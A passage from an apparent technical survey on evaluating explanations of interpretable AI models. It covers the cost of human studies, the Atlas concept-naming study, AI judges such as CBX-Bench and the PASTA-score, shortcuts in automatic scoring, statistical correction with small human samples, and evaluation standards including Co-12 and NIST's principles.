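Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are fairly cheap. Sun paid 12 of them £3 each for about 20 minutes of work. They judged 120 explanations, each seen by three people, for £36 in pay. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which introduced the CBM method LaBo, had people rate 100 concepts from each of 11 datasets, with three annotations per concept. It paid 477 workers $14.50 an hour, or $2,100 in total.

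Long explanations cost more to evaluate because people can judge fewer of them in one session. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) paid 125 participants $12 an hour to work with explanations of different lengths. For the version with 32 concepts, the researchers showed each person five images instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming. They recruited 50 people for that version and 25 for each of the others.

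A study with four groups of 1,470 answers needs 5,880 answers. If each takes a minute, crowd workers at $12 an hour would cost about $1,200, which is little compared with the cost of developing most models. The same study with doctors would take 98 hours of their time. At ten images per person, as in Furby and colleagues' dermatology study, each group would need 147 experts, before allowing for repeated answers.

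### Naming the 33,732 concepts of Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues used human participants to test whether the names in Atlas, Steerling-8B's concept library, make sense. The AI model that wrote the names could have produced a fluent name for a group of texts with nothing meaningful in common.

The researchers chose 100 of the 33,732 concepts. For each, they listed the words most characteristic of passages with that concept, ranked by

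lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word with a lift of 10 is ten times as common in those passages as in the whole collection. For "birds", the list might include "plumage" and "nest". Nine people saw the lists without the Atlas names. They named the lists themselves and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept.

The average rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55% were a 4 or 5, meaning the person recognised a concept, 27% were a 3, and 17% were a 1 or 2. The ICC was 0.43, so less than half of the variation in these ratings came from differences between the concepts. People agreed unanimously on whether the words were coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

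In a second round, eight people again used the word lists, this time to score names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5. They didn't know who or what had written each name, and nobody scored names they had written themselves.

| Name | Average score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas name, written by AI | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 | 402 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
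| Name of a neighbouring concept in the library's subject index | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

In direct comparisons, an Atlas name had a 62% chance of scoring higher than a human name for the same concept. Polished wording could account for some of the Atlas names' half-point lead over human names, but style alone does not explain their high scores, since names of other concepts were probably just as fluent and scored much lower. The AI also had more information, because it saw 50 to 100 tags from each group of texts.

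Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates their method of naming concepts, but not every individual name. Some word lists were ambiguous, and some concepts require expert knowledge that the annotators may have lacked. The annotators also judged the names against word lists instead of the original documents.

Repeating both rounds for the whole library would take about 102,000 written names and just over a million scores. At a minute per name and ten seconds per score, that is about 4,500 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At $14.50 an hour, it would cost about $66,000. A smaller check, with three ratings of each Atlas name and no competing names, would need 101,196 ratings. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) recruited 20 participants for each concept. At that rate, Atlas would need about 675,000 answers.

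A company that trains language models can afford these sums if crowd workers are good enough, but for many concepts they are not. More than 3,700 concepts belong to areas of mathematics such as analysis, geometry and algebra, and a person who doesn't know the field can't tell whether a technical name fits. Checking the names also doesn't show whether the model's own directions match them. Testing that with three ratings of every direction in each of the model's three versions would add about 304,000 ratings.

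### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned testing or feedback by people in their title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their method on people. The search must have missed studies that appear only in the body of a paper, but even if the true number were ten times higher, only 7% of the papers would have included such a test.

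Other reviews found higher rates in narrower sets of papers. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, 22% of which reported user studies.

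Cost is probably one reason machine learning researchers avoid user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that the extra time and expense deter researchers, though they call this anecdotal. They also note that user studies are more common in human-computer interaction research, so habits within a field matter too.

Models that are interpretable by design still need to be tested with people, who often failed to identify BagNet's output even from its faithful heat maps. Yet some of the papers that Suh and colleagues marked as untested gave a further reason for skipping such experiments, claiming that a method explainable by design does not need them.

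### Who answers, and whether a chatbot helps

Researchers often recruit the people they can reach. Suh and colleagues found many studies that recruited college students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, and several that relied on two or three experts. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which proposes a new kind of CBM, ran its survey internally and received 39 responses. The survey showed people only images that the methods had classified correctly, so it could not test whether the explanations help people notice mistakes.

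Participants may also get their answers from an AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise a text. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some AI-written answers. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. Researchers mostly look for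 a typical AI style or very fast answers, but neither is a reliable sign of AI use.

These figures are for written answers and may not apply to tasks where people only click a choice. They matter for studies like the one on Atlas, which compares names written by people with names written by an AI. A participant who asks a chatbot for a name removes the difference the study is meant to measure.

Excluding suspicious answers raises the cost further. A study that discards 30% of its answers must collect 2,100 to keep 1,470. This calculation assumes the discarded answers are a random selection, but researchers who judge by style may remove answers from careful writers and keep chatbot answers that pass as human.

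### Why results do not transfer

A developer can't always save money by relying on earlier studies of similar explanations, because the results often depend on the interface, the task and the users. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, a short warning removed the harm from showing a model's weights. In Bogani and colleagues' study, editing concepts was associated with higher accuracy on birds but not on emails.

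Studies also disagree about trust. A meta-analysis of 97 user studies, summarised in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, found that interactive explanations increase trust. Yet in Bogani and colleagues' study, participants who edited concepts were less impressed by the system than those who saw only its output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a survey that found similar inconsistencies in results on trust, understanding and performance, and attributed them mainly to differences in how researchers run their studies.

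Users' backgrounds also matter. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, cite repeated findings that people with technical training respond differently to explanations. They reviewed 220 user studies and found that in 88%, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. In 68%, the researchers drew conclusions about people or users in general, beyond the group they had tested. Such broad conclusions can make a study look more reusable than it is.

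In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) reviewed 607 papers with user studies and found that most were far removed from real users and situations. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about the model. Without such a control, developers can't tell whether a benefit came from the content of the explanations or merely from having one.

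### What a small study can settle

None of this means that a study has to grow with the model. For a question about an average, the required sample depends on the precision that researchers want and hardly at all on the size of the library. Hickey and colleagues give a rule for estimating a proportion:

margin of error ≈ 1/√n

A random sample of 400 concepts is enough to estimate the share with good names to within about 5 percentage points, even for a library of a million concepts. Each sampled concept would need a reliable verdict, perhaps from several raters, but a few thousand ratings would be enough.

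The Atlas study tested whether AI-written names are about as good as human ones on average, and 34 concepts were enough for a fairly clear answer. The estimated lead was 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.65. Madsen and colleagues calculate that 20 fully rated concepts would have given more than 99% power, but they based that figure on the lead they had already observed, so it adds little information beyond the interval.

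The average coherence of 3.52 may not hold for the whole library, because the sample does not match the library's mix of subjects. The researchers took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. Science is therefore only a tenth of the sample, though it makes up 38% of the library.

A small study can't identify the bad names. If the words behind 17% of the concepts were incoherent, the library would contain about 5,700 such concepts, nearly all outside the sample. If the model used all concepts equally often, an explanation with 32 named concepts would include five or six incoherent ones on average. A developer could reasonably choose Atlas over human naming because of the study, but a user who needs to know whether a particular explanation is sound would need its concepts checked.

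Human evaluation becomes impractical when it involves checking individual concepts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls manual evaluation a substantial bottleneck for research on AI systems that produce explanations automatically. Researchers increasingly use AI judges to evaluate explanations, as *CBX-Bench* (2026) does for CBMs. While building Atlas, Guide Labs had a language model rate 21.3 million pairs of tags and passages and three people rate the tags on 50 passages.

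## Using AI judges in place of people

An AI judge can rate thousands of explanations for a few dollars. To know whether its ratings can replace people's, researchers have to check how often the judge agrees with people and which quality of an explanation it measures. *CBX-Bench*, which ranks CBMs by their explanations, began with human judgments.

### How far people agree with each other

The researchers took 100 photographs each from the bird dataset, ImageNet-100, and the scene dataset Places365. They compared explanations from LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite two at a time, which gave three pairs per photograph and 900 in total. Annotators, mostly students, saw the photograph, its correct class, both models' outputs, and up to five concepts from each model with their contributions. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three annotators judged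 each pair, giving 2,700 judgments.

All three annotators agreed on only 283 pairs, or 31.4%, even with both kinds of tie counted as the same answer. Two of the three agreed on another 508, and all three answered differently on the remaining 109. On average, two annotators gave the same answer about half the time, compared with 37.5% if they had chosen at random among the four options. A judge that agreed perfectly with one annotator would therefore often disagree with another.

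### A council of five judges

The judges are five small vision-language models from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. Each one rates a single explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers combine the five ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40

Ratings of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 6 add up to 32, so q is 27/40, or 0.675. A CBM's score on a dataset is its average q over the 100 photographs.

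The researchers also tried showing the judges two explanations at once, as they had done with people. Swapping the positions of the explanations changed between 17.2% and 33.2% of the answers, depending on the judge. Rating each explanation separately avoids this problem, and the researchers can still tell which of two explanations the council prefers by comparing the scores.

| Human judgments used for comparison | Agreement with the council | Agreement by chance |
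|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences, majority | 70.7% | 50% |
| Clear preferences, unanimous | 83.3% | 50% |
| Preferences and ties, majority | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Preferences and ties, unanimous | 75.6% | 34.9% |

The 34.9% is the probability that two random rankings of three models agree on a given pair. There are 13 such rankings if ties are allowed. The pair is in one order in 5 of them, in the other order in 5, and tied in 3, so the probability is (5² + 5² + 3²)/13².

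The council does better than chance, but these figures probably overstate its agreement with people a little. The researchers left out the pairs on which people had no majority opinion. They also used the same human answers both to choose the best of 21 combinations of judge and rating scale and to measure its agreement with people. The 70.7% seems to come from 99 photographs with three comparisons each, so the margin of error is at least 5 percentage points either way. The unanimous results come from far fewer photographs.

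Combining five judges into a council helped mainly when people clearly preferred one explanation. The best single judge agreed with people in 63.3% of those cases. When ties were included, it agreed in 57.5% of cases, slightly above the council's 56.9%. A single judge often gives two explanations the same rating, which counts as an error whenever people had a preference. Adding the five judges' ratings together breaks most of these ties, which may explain much of the council's advantage on clear preferences.

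### Accuracy and explanation scores give different rankings

The researchers then used the council to rank five CBMs. These are the results on ImageNet-100:

| Model | Explanation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.737 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.553 | 73.2% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.550 | 81.6% |
| LF-CBM | 0.500 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.371 | 84.1% |

The most accurate model, V2C-CBM, has the lowest explanation score. It also has the lowest explanation score on the bird dataset, where it is the second most accurate. On Places365, which has results for only three of the models, the rankings by accuracy and explanation score are identical.

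The human study did not include CaBM or V2C-CBM, so nobody has checked the council's first and last places against people's preferences. CaBM takes its concepts from a written caption of the photograph, and such concepts tend to describe plainly visible things, which could raise a judge's ratings whether or not they explain the output well. In the middle of the table, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite differ by a total of about 13 rating points over 500 ratings each, too little to say which is better.

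### PASTA's 633,000 human ratings

CBX-Bench covers only CBMs. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) built PASTA, a dataset that also includes post-hoc explanations. It covers 20 explanation methods, seven image classifiers and 1,000 images. Five people rated each of 21,100 explanations from 1 to 5 on six questions, giving 633,000 ratings. The first question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would have explained the class. The others were about trust, clarity, and how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. All 24 annotators were based in India, and their average age was 25.

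The published scores allow a comparison between designed and post-hoc explanations. These are the average ratings on the first question:

| Kind of explanation | Number of method and model combinations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the model | 4 | 2.6 |
| Post-hoc heat map of an ordinary network | 37 | 2.8 |
| Post-hoc method applied to a CBM's concepts | 5 | 3.0 |

The built-in explanations did slightly worse, but there were only four, and the choice of network often mattered more. For example, FullGrad, a heat-map method, scored 3.50 on one network and 2.28 on another.

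In two closer comparisons, the models' built-in explanations also scored lower than post-hoc ones. People gave one CBM's own explanation 2.20 and a SHAP explanation of the same model 3.09. B-cos, a version of the image network ResNet-50 with special layers that produce a heat map, scored 2.86, while thirteen post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 3.1.

Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer heat maps to lists of concepts. But on the first question, the plain average over methods is about 2.8 for both.

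They also trained an automatic judge, the PASTA-score. A vision-language model turns the explanation into a list of numbers, and a small network predicts the human rating from that list and the predicted class. They tested it on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. On the first question, its best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single annotator's correlation was 0.84, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the annotator's own vote helped determine the most common rating. On whether an explanation was easy to understand, the judge's correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.72 for an annotator.

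### The judges measure plausibility

The CBX-Bench council and the PASTA-score receive the explanation, the predicted class and the image (directly or through a heat map). Neither has access to the model's computation, so they can only assess whether the explanation looks right.

The instructions for the *CBX-Bench* judges include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", but it covers only whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". A judge can assess this from general knowledge of birds, and could object to a meaningless name like "bird pizza" or to a high value for a crest that isn't in the photograph. But it could not discover that a zebra's "striped" value secretly identifies the animal, because the explanation looks sensible.

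The display can also mislead the judges. The researchers rescale a model's five largest contributions to add up to 1, so a model that uses only five concepts looks the same as LF-CBM. Srivastava and colleagues found that LF-CBM's outputs often depend on more than five. The judges cannot take this difference into account, and neither could the people in the human study.

The scoring does not verify that an explanation came from the model that supposedly produced it. Developers submit their own predictions and concept contributions for a fixed set of images. If someone submitted five convincing concepts written by a chatbot for each image, the council could rank these invented explanations first. The researchers say that a high rank does not prove full faithfulness.

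PASTA provides evidence that this concern applies in practice. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the human ratings of heat maps with four versions of a removal test for faithfulness. The correlations for the first question ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. Among the methods applied to ResNet-50 and its B-cos version, people liked FullGrad best, but it tied for the lowest faithfulness score, 0.11. LIME and B-cos tied for the highest, 0.15, and were among the three methods people liked least. These differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between images, and removal tests have problems of their own. Still, a judge trained to imitate such ratings is unlikely to learn to assess faithfulness.

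Optimising an explanation for the judge makes the problem worse. The researchers modified RISE, a method that builds heat maps by hiding random parts of an image. Normally it gives weight to the parts that matter most to the model's output. They replaced some of that weight with the PASTA-score:

weight = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × model's score for the class

With a small λ, the heat maps located objects slightly better. With λ = 1, the model's output no longer affected the weights, and the heat maps began to highlight invented regions and omit real ones.

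An AI judge can help test faithfulness if the material it receives comes from the model's computation. For example, the judge of Steerling-8B's concepts compares each concept's name with the words that the concept's direction favours. Measuring those words links the test to the model, so the judge only has to compare words.

### Scores that do not depend on the explanation

A judge's score may also reveal less about the explanation than it seems to. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined automatic tests of explanations for features inside language models, such as the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. In one test, called fuzzing, a judge reads an explanation like "names of birds" and a set of short texts with some words marked, then says whether the marked words fit the explanation. The marked words activate the feature in the positive examples, while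 in the negative examples the feature is inactive and the marks are arbitrary.

The program that builds these examples can reveal the answer through the number of marks in a text. On Neuronpedia, a public website about language-model features, negative examples had 3.6 marks on average and positive ones 1.9. All negatives in the same test had the same number of marks, so someone who knows this number can answer "yes" whenever a text has a different number, without reading the text.

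Chen tried this rule on 1,001 stored tests of 500 features. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. A version of the rule that has to work out the number from the marks reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Position can also reveal the answer. In 91% of the positive examples, the word that activated the feature most was exactly in the middle. In an older OpenAI dataset, judges had to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to each word. The files list the five texts with the strongest responses first. Predicting a high value for every word in those five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 had not seen the order of the texts, so it could not have used this clue.

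Chen proposes four checks:

1. Report the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation next to the judge's score.
2. Cut the texts at random positions, so that the most important word can be anywhere, and keep the special marker at the start of each text when measuring the feature's activity.
3. Mark the negative examples in the same way as the positive ones, with the same distribution of numbers and positions.
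4. If a judge predicts a value for each word, report how well it ranks the words within each text. Otherwise, it can score well just by recognising which texts activate the feature at all.

Another control gives the judge an explanation that belongs to a different feature. On texts cut at random positions, the judgments of a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's true activity when it received the right explanation, and 0.013 when it received a wrong one. This is good evidence that Jev used the explanation.

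Judges may not use the shortcut. When Chen removed the clues in the marks, the accuracy of the counting rule fell to chance, but that of one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that the clues had put features in the wrong order. The problem is that the level of a score can mislead. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is below the 0.97 that counting marks gives, though it seems high on its own.

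Judges of CBMs could take a similar shortcut. The *CBX-Bench* judges receive the correct class and the model's output, so a judge could rate correct outputs highly and ignore the concepts. Rankings by accuracy and by explanation differ on two datasets, which suggests that the council does more than check whether the output is correct. Researchers could measure how much the concepts affect the ratings by scoring the same outputs with concept lists taken from other photographs.

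### Language models as simulated users

Researchers can have a language model do the task that a human participant would do, rather than ask it for its opinion of an explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for forward simulation. A language model learned about a text classifier from its concepts, and in some versions also from examples of its outputs. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations. The researchers ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

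One study compared five ways of extracting concepts from a classifier. Non-negative matrix factorization, which represents each internal state as a sum of parts with no negative amounts, ranked first with all three language models used as simulated users. Two other methods did worse overall than giving no explanation.

When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no measurable difference, because GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts itself and often gave the same answer as the classifier. Explanations helped only after Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". They acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

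Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether experiments on language models rank conditions in the same order as experiments on people. They adapted five published experiments on people and ran them with 14 language models. In one experiment, participants had learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit, with the help of different kinds of explanation. The researchers compared rankings because language models often match people on which condition did best without matching their scores.

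| Experiment | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Choosing films | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from explanations | 0.71 |
| Making decisions with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a classifier | 0.57 |
| Acting on advice after a loan rejection | 0.51 |

(In the loan experiment, the figure shows how consistently the language models were less willing to follow more demanding advice, as people had been.)

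The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best, with 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst, with 0.31. Newer models were not always better. On improving a classifier, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both had a correlation of −0.5 with people's ranking, while the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced the same ranking as people.

These correlations are less convincing than they look, because three of the experiments ranked only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with the human ranking, so a random order would do so half the time. The researchers also treat the human ranking as certain, although the differences between human groups were sometimes small.

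Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which the order of two explanations is sure to survive. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be the average human results with explanations i and j, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the simulated users' errors in reproducing them. The order stays the same if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

A simulated user can be much more accurate than people and still rank explanations correctly, as long as it overestimates people's accuracy by about the same amount with each. In the alcohol experiment, people got 63.6% right after one kind of explanation and 61.4% after another, so a simulated user would reverse the ranking if its overestimate for the second were more than 2.2 percentage points larger than for the first. Simulated users are therefore better suited to comparing very different explanations than to choosing between two similar CBMs.

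AI judges are also poor substitutes for people on tasks the judges can already do. In one experiment on classifying short biographies, the language models did so well without explanations that adding them could improve the results only slightly. None of the five experiments tested a CBM or another neural network built to be interpretable, so it remains unknown how well AI judges agree with people on those models. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated users to narrow down a list of methods before a human study, but do not expect them to replace the study.

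### Why more judges do not solve the problem

Averaging many judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If any two of N equally good judges have errors with correlation γ, their average is as precise as that of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges. This has the same form as the correction for repeated answers about one photograph. *RoPoLL* (2026) considers correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 typical for language models from different families. At 0.4, five judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.5.

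In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the distribution of answers from 32 language models with the distribution from many people who had labelled the same sentences. On three tasks, the models together matched the human distribution as accurately as a random sample of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people, respectively. Li, Yu and Li extrapolated that adding more models of the same kind would never raise this above about four people.

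When Li and colleagues replaced one or two strong but similar judges in a small panel with individually weaker ones, the panel made more varied errors and became slightly more accurate. CBX-Bench uses two judges from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, so its judges may make similar mistakes. Its developers do not report how strongly the judges' errors correlate.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

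If all judges are too generous in the same way, averaging their scores leaves the error in place. A small sample of human ratings can remove it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls such a sample essential.

Let J be the judge's rating of an explanation and Y the rating a person would give. The average human rating is the average judge rating plus the average difference between the two:

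E[Y] = E[J] + E[Y − J]

The judge is cheap, so researchers can estimate the first term from a large number N of explanations. They estimate the second from a random sample of n other explanations that people rate too:

estimate = mean of J over N + mean of (Y − J) over n

The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is. If a judge always scores 10 points too high, the average difference is −10 points, which cancels the bias.

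Suppose a company wants to know what share of 33,732 concept names people would accept. People and a judge both check a random sample of 400 names, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 252 | 12 |
| People reject | 60 | 76 |

The judge accepts 312 of the 400 names (78%) and people accept 264 (66%), so the judge's rate is 12 points higher. If the judge accepts 80% of the remaining 33,332 names, the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

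The AI judge's estimate of 80% has a margin of error of only 0.4 points, but it is about 12 points too high. The human sample alone gives 66%, with a margin of 4.6 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of 4.0 points.

Its variance shows where the improvement comes from:

variance = Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n

The first term almost disappears when N is large. The average of people's ratings alone would have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the judge helps if its differences from people vary less than people's ratings do. If J and Y have equal variance and correlation ρ, then Var(Y − J) = 2(1 − ρ)Var(Y), so the corrected estimate has a higher variance than people's ratings alone when the correlation is below 0.5.

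A method called *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean of Y over n + λ × (mean of J over N − mean of J over n)

With λ = 1 this is the correction above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. When N is much larger than n, the variance is approximately

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n

The covariance, Cov(Y, J), measures how much the two ratings rise and fall together. The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, J)/Var(J). Putting this value back into the formula gives

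variance = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n

The number of human ratings needed for a given precision therefore falls by a fraction of about ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) recommends this rule of thumb for planning studies. In the example, ρ is 0.59 and the best λ is about 0.67. The estimate becomes 66 + 0.67 × (80 − 78) = 67.3%, with a margin of 3.8 points. A human study without the judge would need about 600 names for the same precision.

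The next table applies both corrections to the comparison between success rates of 60% and 65%, which took about 1,470 human answers per group. It assumes that the judge's answers vary as much as the human answers and far outnumber them.

| Correlation between judge and people | Human answers per group, λ = 1 | Human answers per group, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,060 | 1,340 |
| 0.5 | 1,470 | 1,100 |
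| 0.7 | 880 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 290 | 280 |

Current judges of explanations are near the top of this table. The PASTA-score would save about a quarter of the human ratings, if its rank correlation of 0.50 is a fair guide. The CBX-Bench council agrees with people 70.7% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 2 × 0.707 − 1 = 0.41 for a choice between two explanations in random order. It would therefore save about 17% of the human judgments, or 44% if it agreed with people 83.3% of the time.

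When two models explain the same images, an AI judge's usefulness for comparing them depends on how well the differences between its ratings of the two models correlate with the differences between people's ratings. Chen, Guo and Li point out that this correlation can be higher or lower than the correlation between the ratings themselves. A judge may easily tell a good explanation from a terrible one but be unable to tell two similar CBMs apart, in which case using it to compare them saves almost no human rating work.

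The best λ also has to be estimated from data. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that with few human labels, this estimate is noisy and can offset part of the gain.

Researchers have to draw the human sample from the same explanations as the average they want to correct. A judge may rate VLG-CBM's explanations accurately and CaBM's too highly, so a correction based on the first could be wrong for the second. Each new model therefore needs some human ratings of its own. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can't identify which of the other 33,332 names are bad.

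The human task determines what the corrected number measures. If people say which explanation they prefer, that number is a more precise estimate of plausibility. To estimate usefulness, researchers could have a few hundred people predict the model's outputs and have a language model do the same for thousands of other inputs.

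## What a standard evaluation protocol would need

A corrected judge score estimates how many explanations people would accept, but everyone could accept the explanations of a model that leaks. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's explanations therefore needs results from several kinds of test. Developers choose the tests themselves. Guide Labs picked four measures for Steerling-8B's concepts, and none involves a user. A standard protocol would fix the tests, their order and the results that count as failures before anyone scores a model.

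### What existing proposals cover

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining AI models. A third supported their method only with individual examples. The review proposes evaluating twelve properties, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co".

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (faithfulness), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers), consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (why this output and not another), covariate complexity (how hard the features are to understand) |
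| Presentation | Compactness (size), composition (format), confidence (how certain the model or the explanation is) |
| User | Context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (plausibility), controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation) |

The list separates correctness from coherence, so an explanation isn't counted as faithful just because it looks right. It leaves out task accuracy, which describes the model rather than the explanation. It offers a choice of tests for most properties, and papers choose different ones. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains classifications of time series, lists five of the twelve properties as covered. It measures coherence as agreement between different explanation methods, whereas Nauta and colleagues define it as agreement with what people already know. Two papers can therefore both report "coherence" but measure different things.

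In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) apply the list to prototype networks. They consider the reasoning of these networks correct by design, so they ask for correctness tests only on the image patches that represent the prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that invisible changes to an image could move a match from a bird's head to its stomach, but Nauta and Seifert discuss this under continuity rather than correctness. A developer could therefore report perfect correctness for a network that matches patches no person would consider similar.

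Toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI calculate many measures automatically, which helps two laboratories get the same number from the same explanation. They mainly evaluate post-hoc methods that score each input feature, and their measures would not detect that a CBM's "striped" value also encodes the animal's identity.

The closest thing to a full procedure comes from genomics. In *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers and found that 86% used a single explanation method and most reported only one to three successful cases. They then ran five post-hoc methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. For two of the five proteins, the regions the methods highlighted rarely overlapped the true binding site.

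Their guidelines begin with checks that take little work, such as using at least three explanation methods, comparing them with random explanations and reporting results for all test cases. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, researchers should stop there. Otherwise they move on to faithfulness tests and then laboratory experiments, registering the experimental targets in advance and reporting every failure. The guidelines include no test of whether explanations help a biologist make better decisions. Comparing three methods also makes little sense for a CBM, which has one built-in explanation. The nearest equivalent is to train the same design several times and compare the explanations.

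Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about a model's inner workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Other researchers should be able to prove a claim wrong, find the same mechanism again in new runs, and use it to anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. The paper rates four families of methods and concludes that none meets all three standards. CBMs get a "maybe" for reproducibility and fail on prediction. The paper gives no tests or thresholds for the standards, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same model meets them.

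Barbiero and colleagues set a pass mark by turning each requirement of their Standard Interpretable Model into a formula whose value is zero or less when a model meets the requirement. They argue that checking the requirements, once chosen, takes no user study. This is true of the requirement that the concepts fully determine the output, which researchers can check by calculation. Their argument is less convincing for the requirement that each concept mean the same to the model and the user, because testing it takes data on what users mean. Researchers also need experiments with people to establish how complex a rule a user can follow.

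| Proposal | Task accuracy | Faithfulness | Ordinary model for comparison | Test with people | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-12 properties | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quantus and OpenXAI | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Genomics guidelines | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | In principle |
| Standard Interpretable Model | In its experiments | Yes | In its experiments | For some claims | Yes |

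### What NIST and ISO/IEC require

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), report IR 8312 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs and that its intended users should understand them. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough. The fourth principle, explanation accuracy, requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system produced its output. The report separates this from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right.

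NIST's report reviews several tests of explanation accuracy, such as deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, but does not prescribe one. It allows flexibility in the choice of measure because a short explanation may suit a beginner even though it omits details that an expert needs. NIST also found little work on testing whether systems recognise their limits, for example whether a bird classifier shown an apple answers that it can't find a bird.

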